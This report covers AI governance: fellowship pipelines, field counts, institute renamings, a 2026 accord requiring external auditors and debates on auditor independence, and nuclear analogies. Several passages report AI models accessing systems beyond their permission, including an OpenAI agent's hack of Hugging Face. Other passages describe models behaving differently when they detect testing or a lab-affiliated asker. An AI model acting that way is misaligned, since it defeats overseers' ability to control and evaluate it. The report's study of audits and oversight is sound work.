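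### What the fellows changed

For that evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven supervisors, and asked the fellows what they had done. Seven had written letters for members to send to agencies or companies, and six had worked on hearings. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. Supervisors especially valued having fellows in meetings with lobbyists, because the fellows could spot false claims about technology. Shorr said he was not trying to judge the programme's performance, so the praise calls for caution. The list of tasks is more reliable and suggests that most fellows had little chance to write laws.

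Some fellows changed their offices' work. One phoned other offices whose technology proposals seemed misguided and sometimes persuaded them to drop the proposals. Two early fellows stayed on as permanent staff for Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. TechCongress counted this as its clearest success because it aimed to show offices that the expertise was worth paying for. A company that had lost an argument to one of these fellows might have objected to the influence of an unelected outsider.

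The best evidence on Horizon concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls" and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to continue in government. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

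Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because hosts choose their fellows. Seven of the ten decisions to host in Shorr's sample were based on the office's committee assignments, so these offices already had technology on their agenda. A senator who is hostile to China might want an expert on chips, but might have introduced a chip bill anyway. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which makes a single party line unlikely, but export controls had support in both parties.

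The Senate's work is a partial test of Politico's fear. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, gave long-term risks one of the roadmap's eight sections, and left most of the rules to committees. Blumenthal's licensing proposal did not become law. If the fellows were trying to make Congress put catastrophic risks first, they had not succeeded by the end of 2024, though critics could fairly reply that the roadmap also did little about present harms.

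The research community had more direct influence where its members became officials. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth's second progress report, listed 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Security agencies already worried about the first two, but hardly anyone outside AI safety research had worried about AI systems deceiving their developers. Within six months of the taskforce's first hires, the UK government was paying people to look for such deception. Ministers kept the institute that succeeded the taskforce but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

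## AI governance, 2025 and 2026: more trainees, new certificates and a demand for auditors

By 2025 AI governance had public employers in London, Washington and Brussels, and private funders willing to train candidates for those jobs. The training then grew much faster than the public offices. In September 2026 six large companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors, a job that few governance fellowships had been preparing people for.

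### Counting a small field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, puts the field at 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Its sole author, who published it on a forum, listed every organisation known to work on AI safety, looked at its team page, LinkedIn and publications, and then estimated its staff by "an intuitive guess". The 2025 total consists of about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work, which includes policy research, forecasting and advocacy. Organisations labelled "governance" in the author's table account for only 223 of the 500.

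Some of the individual guesses look low. The table lists 20 people at Georgetown's CSET, which had more than 50 full-time staff in 2022, and 50 at the EU's AI Office, for which the Commission had planned more than 140. The author may have counted only those who work specifically on safety.

Growth between 2022 and 2025 is harder to establish than either year's total. The 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, but the 2025 version gives more than 100. The later version includes organisations found since 2022. Unlike the earlier one, it also assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff, so it counts DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. Part of the apparent growth therefore consists of people the first count missed. If the field really had 600 workers in 2022, it grew by about 80 per cent in three years, not 175 per cent. One reader concluded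 from the past revisions that the 2025 total was itself probably 50 to 100 per cent too low.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time roles in AI safety. If the 1,100 figure were right and used the same definition, BlueDot would have taught almost the entire field. Growth since 2025 may explain some of the difference, but the two figures probably cover different jobs.

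### Two thousand fellows a year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on hiring in late April 2026, counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and gives a best guess that they produce graduates "in the mid-hundreds" each year. Technical programmes were expecting another 2,000 to 2,500. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, which run such programmes, estimated about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows for 2026. The estimates are compatible if Kairos and Constellation counted policy researchers as research fellows.

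By any of these figures, the programmes have more training places in a year than the whole field had employees in 2025, but one person can fill several places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a ladder of fellowships from introductory to advanced. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published biographies of its 28 fellows in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, and five had already held a fellowship in AI safety, governance or law elsewhere.

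Acceptance rates depend on who counts as an applicant. MATS, a research fellowship that began as a part-time project of Stanford students, accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The 2025 rate is about 7 per cent if we leave out people who abandoned the application halfway. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts the usual class at about 120, which would make the acceptance rate about 5.5 per cent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports rates below 3 per cent at many other research fellowships.

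Suppose that 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, which have 40 places apiece. Each programme accepts 4 per cent of its applicants, but there are 200 places in total, so up to one in five applicants gets in somewhere. Low acceptance rates do show that selectors have little time for each form. The review suggests that selectors probably turn away many capable people more or less at random, and proposes that programmes refer applicants they narrowly reject to one another.

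Meanwhile employers complain that they cannot find staff. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most fellows are young and need supervision, and there are too few experienced researchers to provide it, so organisations hire only juniors who can already work alone. GovAI, the former Oxford group, said in November 2026 that the roles most in demand included operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers.

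In governance, the review points to a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The evidence is thin. Some of it is unpublished, and the fullest public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023. Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, some of which exist to train people. Still, the Hewlett Foundation heard the same complaint about cyber policy for most of a decade, after spending far more money on the problem.

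Many government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and nearly all are in a few capitals, so a well-trained graduate from Nairobi cannot simply apply to the institute in London. The review's readers pointed out that most fellowships are also in the United States and Britain.

AI companies now train people themselves. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows in its safety research programme since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, which began in September. These programmes increase the number of people able to examine advanced models, but their graduates will have learnt the work from companies they might later examine on someone else's behalf.

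### What the certificates certify

The International Association of Privacy Professionals began offering the new field's first widely available exam in 2024, for a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. The exam's 100 multiple-choice questions cover how AI works, why organisations need rules for it, which laws and standards apply, and how to govern the building and use of AI systems. Candidates need no work experience, whereas the computer security certificate CISSP requires five years. In 2025, ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, introduced a certificate in auditing AI for people who already hold an auditing qualification.

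Somebody with the privacy association's certificate should be able to tell a bank what to document before it lets software rank job applicants. The exam tests this skill because companies will pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for an opinion on whether a legislature should make audits compulsory or what an inspector should look for inside a laboratory, so the certificate is good evidence that its holder understands compliance but weak evidence of public policy skill.

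People who want policy jobs use fellowships as their credential instead. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered $21,000 for three months in Washington and required no degree. GovAI selected fellows through a written application, an abstract reasoning test, interviews and reference checks. It judged applicants on clear writing, relevant expertise, judgement and a serious interest in using their careers to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. A former fellow can show an employer that a respected group thought them clever and committed, but the fellowship doesn't certify that they know any law. Affiliation with the Hastings Center gave young bioethicists a similar credential in the 1980s.

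Selecting trainees for commitment can help pass the founders' outlook to the next generation, as Dafoe openly intended in his 2020 argument for field-building. GovAI has made some effort to widen its intake. It calls its Washington fellowship bipartisan and lists the conservative Heritage Foundation among the places where GovAI alumni, affiliates and staff have worked. It also runs a free course, five hours a week for 12 weeks, for people who already work in American government offices and think tanks, which avoids the problem of training people for jobs that may not exist.

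Universities offer a third route. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre has taught a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society since 2021, and other universities have added courses in AI policy. A degree takes longer than a fellowship and usually costs the student money, but a ministry's personnel staff will recognize a master's degree and may not have heard of MATS.

### Institutes without "safety" in their names

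Two of the public institutes that many fellows hoped to join changed their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with orders to develop voluntary standards and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. Australia, which set up its institute later, still used "Safety" in the name.

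The government AI bodies remained small employers. The 2025 workforce count, which relies on guesswork, estimates that the British institute had 75 people, CAISI 10 and the EU's AI Office 50. Together, these 135 people made up about one in eight of the workers counted.

The wording at international summits has changed in the same way. The declaration from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. In New Delhi in 2026, governments emphasised the security of AI systems and voluntary, industry-led measures, which MeriTalk notes is close to the Trump administration's position.

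The new names matter most to the ethics community. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination had some prospect of work at the British institute when the taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury in 2023, but has much less now. People who study cyberattacks or biological weapons have better prospects than before, because security ministries already understood those dangers and had budgets for them.

Work on the founders' concerns has continued since the renaming, though the word "safety" is used less. In July 2025 the British institute opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The accord that President Trump signed with the six companies on 29 September 2026 also covers alignment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies are to monitor their models'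 capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also make sure that models do not break into other systems.

Philosophers and safety researchers deserve only part of the credit for that list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed incidents during 2026 in which a model reached systems it was not supposed to access, and these would have got an administration's attention without any fellowship. The earlier research probably mattered more for the remedy, since safety groups had already spent several years working out how outsiders might test a model.

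The backgrounds of new recruits have also changed. At least ten of the 28 IAPS fellows have worked on defence, security or diplomacy for a government or its contractors. They include a Marine Corps pilot, a former British vice-consul in Hong Kong and a retired army officer who taught philosophy at West Point. Two of the others are doctoral students in philosophy, the discipline in which AI governance began.

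### The auditors' deadline

Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor the models during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

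The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the government's AI task force agreed on some with the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Two state laws come at about the same time.

| Date | Who | What they must do, or have promised to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
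| 31 December 2026 | The six signatories | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for controls | No |
| 1 January 2027 | Developers covered by New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | The six signatories | Have minimum standards for controls; aim to hold the first board review | No |
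| From 2028 | Large developers covered by Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Yes |

Trump called the accord morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, then receive the first report whenever it and the auditor chose.

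The New York law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, does not require audits, but it creates public jobs by putting an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office's staff will need to read safety frameworks and judge whether they have any substance. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois act, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. An annual legal requirement is a much better basis for a profession than a promise to a president, because a firm can train staff for work it knows will recur.

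### Who can do the work

The accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but readers can confirm the omissions in the two-page accord.

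Two kinds of organisation, with different skills, could fill the role. Assurance firms like Schellman examine whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. National accreditation bodies already vet the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their use of AI. In 2026 the American accountants' institute joined with AIUC, which certifies AI agents, to combine a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

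A well-documented procedure can still miss a dangerous model, so the second kind of organisation tests the models themselves. The best known is METR, a non-profit that grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the US institute. Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers, came out of MATS. Nobody accredits such groups, and no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Their credentials are their published work and companies' willingness to give them access.

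Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. An OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally long before the public does, and a model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from such a rule, but that does not weaken its argument about timing.

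Unlike a company's accounts, an AI model may respond differently depending on who appears to be examining it. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length with people from AI laboratories. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor could therefore unknowingly record a model's best behaviour rather than its usual behaviour.

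Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who by his own count has examined about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team must include the same roles as the development team, since nobody can audit a job they do not understand.

That is a demanding standard for a small field. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and said that these met its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months. The four groups had 94 people between them in the 2025 workforce count. If all six signatories each wanted four teams of Apollo's size at once, they would need 144 people.

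Consultants and contractors will probably fill much of the shortfall. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), its head of AI complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance and ignore, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

### Who chooses the auditor

METR says it takes no money from the leading laboratories, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but other ties are harder to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think such groups are too close to the companies, and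 critics also object to their links with effective altruism. Belonging to that network helped people enter the field ten years ago but can now count against them in Washington.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. He says the rules for accountants would probably require METR to stand aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a laboratory are well suited to evaluating one. Both points are fair, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at the companies would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

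Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Bank supervisors face the same risk, but they work for the state and a bank cannot remove them.

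Apollo's contract with OpenAI determines what it can publish. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from the published reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

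Letting companies choose and dismiss their auditors is probably a bigger problem than having them pay for the audits. American national banks pay the fees that fund their federal supervisor, but the supervisor can still punish them because they cannot switch to a more lenient one.

An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this view. Factories there chose and paid the audit firms that measured their emissions, and the firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

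The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditors, but the six signatories could instead pay into a similar fund and let somebody else assign the auditors. Rechecking would be harder to copy, because a second team can put another probe in a chimney and compare the numbers, while two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was hiding something.

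## What later fields took from the nuclear experience

People who debate how to audit AI companies look to banking and accountancy for models, but when they discuss catastrophe they usually look to nuclear weapons. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution to govern AI, as Horowitz and Kahn recount in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Cyber strategists had looked to nuclear history more than a decade earlier.

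### Deterring an attacker nobody can name

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defence, wrote in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security* (2011) that strategic thinking about cyberspace was "chronologically equivalent to 1960 but conceptually more equivalent to 1950". He meant that analysts had had plenty of time but still could not say how attack, defence and deterrence fitted together.

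Joseph Nye began with the differences between nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Everyone notices a nuclear explosion, but an intruder can leave malicious code undetected in a power grid for months. A cyberattack might send a country back to the economy of the 1990s, while a nuclear war might send it back to the Stone Age. About 90 per cent of American military telephone and internet traffic ran over civilian networks, which the government did not own.

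Of the ideas that cyber policy borrowed from nuclear strategy, deterrence by retaliation fits worst. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim hit back. Someone who launches a missile can count on retaliation, so the attack isn't worthwhile. But if someone breaks into a network and there is only a 5 per cent chance that the victim will identify the intruder and strike back, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain. The victim could threaten a punishment of 1,000, but few people would believe such a threat over stolen files, and a mistake would punish an innocent country.

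A second problem is that intrusions are so frequent that a government that promised to answer each one would be retaliating every day. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but states do not expect to prevent every cyberattack, as Nye noted in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016).

Nye still thought deterrence could work without identifying the attacker. One method is denial, which means improving defences until attacks succeed so rarely that they lose money on average. Another is entanglement, in which an attack would also hurt the attacker, as China would hurt itself by wrecking the American economy. Entanglement does little to restrain a criminal gang, however, and denial consists largely of the patching and password work that the Pentagon's cyber warriors had treated as a support job. Nye kept the nuclear strategists' term "deterrence", but the policy he described was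 closer to ordinary computer security.

He found more to borrow in the history of how governments learned. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so a "nuclear priesthood" could build expensive plans on abstract formulas. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian at the Pentagon, once told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Cyber experts could study real attacks every day, though not yet a cyberwar between states.

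Nye also recounted that in 1957 Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a member of the Gaither committee that he would strike first if he saw Soviet planes massing, whatever national policy was. Cyber commanders may have 300 milliseconds to respond to an attack, so civilians have to settle the rules in advance and leave software to apply them.

Nye advised rivals to begin treaty-making with problems that third parties cause them both. Washington and Moscow agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 and to limit the spread of the bomb in 1968, years before they limited their own missiles. Nye therefore suggested starting with criminals and terrorists in cyberspace. Governments have taken roughly that course. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, but nothing comparable limits what states do to one another's networks.

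### Maas and the power of small groups

AI governance first drew on the nuclear experience in work on weapons. In 2019 Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at Copenhagen, published *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, which challenged the common assumptions that an AI arms race is inevitable and that states will ignore any rule that conflicts with their interests.

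Nuclear history counts against the first assumption. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired it, and South Africa gave it up. Maas credited part of this to norms, which can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them. He challenged the second assumption with Adler's account of how a small group of American experts led the way to the ABM Treaty. A well-organised group might likewise make limits on military AI thinkable.

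Maas's third, less hopeful lesson was that complex systems fail in ways their operators cannot foresee, so a promise to keep weapons under "meaningful human control" will not prevent accidents.

His second lesson depends on Adler being right, and Adler's evidence was weakest on the Soviet side. The experts of 1960 also largely agreed on a causal theory whose arithmetic anyone could check, while AI specialists share no comparable theory of what would make an AI rivalry safer.

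The argument was also flattering to its readers. Maas was an affiliate of GovAI, itself a small community of experts hoping to influence governments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommending Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* called the arms controllers "in many ways similar to the EA community". Readers who saw themselves in the arms controllers could easily overlook Soviet leaders' other reasons for signing.

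### Forty-three works on one analogy

McNamara (2024) observed in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that analogies with nuclear treaties became popular again while the treaties themselves were collapsing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory to discuss AI governance, and sorts them by the problem they address. Hatz selected the works from searches of two academic indexes, a preprint server and the wider web.

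| Problem | What writers borrowed | Where the loan strains |
|---|---|---|
| The early years of a new technology | Attempts to control the bomb in the 1940s | The Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would lock in an American lead |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence, including threats to sabotage a rival's AI project | AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a single weapon |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the 1968 treaty against the spread of the bomb | Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software |
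| Safety rules at home | Reactor licensing, liability law, incident reports | Nobody can fully explain how a model works |

Critics of the analogy usually point to the third column. Hatz replies that writers use nuclear history in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. It gives them a precise language for rivalry and a source of warnings, and it makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people in 1946 discussed handing the bomb to an international body. As an example of a warning, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and concluded that an AI laboratory should not leave its safety work until just before a breakthrough, because its rivals would probably be close behind.

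This is a fair defence of individual papers but a weaker defence of the analogy, partly because of how Hatz chose the works. She excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendations about AI. These criteria would exclude many critics who simply think the comparison is misleading, so the remaining works were likely to find it useful. Her argument also makes it hard to see how the analogy could fail. If nuclear policies that would work for AI and those that would not both count as lessons, then comparing AI with almost anything would produce lessons.

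The better test is whether the same effort spent on another comparison would teach more. Horowitz and Kahn think it would, because the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That distraction remains even if all 43 works are sound.

### Who owns the dangerous thing

RAND, where much of nuclear strategy began, published *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), which compares nuclear technology with three others and gives it no special weight.

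| | Serious risks to safety or security | Military and civilian uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Which model suits AI depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that governments can track, something like the IAEA might work. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to engineers' standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on how to resume them safely.

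Vermeer takes a warning from encryption. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users abroad got it anyway and American software firms lost sales. The weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding decades later. Vermeer expects similar trouble for anyone who tries to control AI by restricting software or a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

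He chose his four technologies because influential people were already proposing to copy the rules governing them. The comparison is therefore useful to officials who hear those proposals, but it leaves out aviation and medicines, which regulators have supervised for much longer.

The cases differ most in who owns the technology. In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, and private parties had little say in what followed. Companies own the leading AI models, so they would have to consent to controls or have a government impose them. This difference is a serious objection to copying arms control, but nuclear history also includes power stations, which private companies built and ran under licence. They are a closer but discouraging precedent for AI. Nye described how the commission and its overseers in Congress came to care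 more about promoting nuclear power than about regulating it, until the government abolished both in the 1970s. He feared the same would happen to a central cyber agency.

Many writers hope to get round the problem by controlling advanced chips the way nuclear agreements control uranium. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and stresses how hard AI's capabilities are to measure. Nuclear negotiators in the 1970s had an easier measurement task, since they could count each other's missile silos.

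### A second RAND

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, head of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, wants to borrow an institution from the nuclear era but not its concepts. In his account, nobody in the late 1940s had the ideas to think clearly about the bomb. Over about fifteen years, RAND and the scholars around it worked out deterrence, second-strike capability and crisis stability, which gave officials a common language for treaties. He argues that AI has no such language, and that even "AI safety" means at least four different things. He thinks existing bodies are poorly placed to supply one because governments rename their institutes, universities close theirs, and company-funded groups drift towards consensus.

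Wallsten therefore proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars, well away from any capital city, with a budget of $12 million a year. AI companies would provide a $250 million endowment that they could never withdraw. By comparison, one European plan for a shared AI laboratory involves 3,000 staff and €35 billion. Wallsten's scholars would not need access to the companies' models, because Schelling and Wohlstetter developed their ideas about deterrence without access to enriched uranium.

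Wallsten himself raises many objections. RAND's analysts were unelected, and their assumption that people behave rationally served them badly in Vietnam. The game theory of the 1950s could handle little more than two players, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. The problem may also be impossible to define because it isn't a single problem.

Wallsten overstates RAND's independence. He calls it independent of the agencies it served, but its client, the Air Force, had no interest in limiting its own forces. A permanent endowment would stop sponsors from threatening to cut off funds later, but they could still influence the choice of the first trustees and scholars, and Wallsten himself says that founders' choices matter more than any later declaration of independence.

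The 1958 Geneva talks are a reason to doubt that the scholars could do without access. Killian's scientists could not answer the Atomic Energy Commission's new data on underground tests because they had no way to check them. An institute that had never examined a model would be in much the same position if a company said that some form of monitoring was impossible.

Wallsten also says the institute should change or close if it has not influenced a single decision within five years. That is admirable, but no funder could enforce it after an irrevocable gift, so the trustees would have to judge whether they had failed.

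### Stability, safety and the forecasters

Wallsten admires the early nuclear strategists' output, while Matias focuses on their financial interests. His essay on Wilson's history suggests that the meanings of "safety" and "alignment" may be as elastic in AI as that of "stability" was in the Cold War. He advises readers to ask how insiders gained their knowledge and who profits from their warnings.

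Matias's main contrast is between forecasting and observation. Officials had to trust experts' predictions about nuclear war, whereas people already use AI every day and outsiders can study what it does. Nye had drawn much the same contrast for cyber. Matias would like governments, universities, charities and audit firms to provide steady jobs for people who do such studies, as they do for medicines and cars. He admits that he has a financial interest in this, since he does such studies himself.

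The contrast works well for a hiring program or a chatbot that millions of people use. It works less well for a model still in development, like the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, because outsiders who study only products on sale would never see it. Some forecasting is therefore unavoidable, though Matias's question about who benefits applies to forecasters on any subject. He also relies on Wilson's account of Bethe and Garwin, parts of which other historians dispute.

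### Who crossed over

Several people took nuclear experience into cyber policy, most clearly Nye. He worked on preventing the spread of the bomb for the Carter administration in the late 1970s and later, according to The CyberWire, sat on the Global Commission on Internet Governance. George Perkovich, who wrote a history of India's bomb, and Ariel Levite, who belonged to both the nuclear and the cyber programmes at the Carnegie Endowment, edited a book of historical analogies, *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite 2017). Herbert Lin co-edited a National Research Council report on cyberattack in 2009 and this year wrote one of the replies to Wilson in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All of them kept their interest in nuclear weapons when they took up cyber policy, whereas Hewlett ended its nuclear grants when it began its cyber ones.

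Less nuclear expertise has moved into AI. Hatz works partly at a centre for nuclear disarmament in Uppsala. The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk in February 2026, described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Both are cases of nuclear organisations taking up AI, not of nuclear specialists moving into AI institutes. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* calls the nuclear community's expertise "urgently needed", which suggests that little of it had reached the AI field.

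Newcomers to AI governance are more likely to learn about the nuclear experience from assigned reading. The reading for one introductory course, BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, includes the early history of nuclear weapons and a list of ways in which AI differs, starting with the role of private companies.
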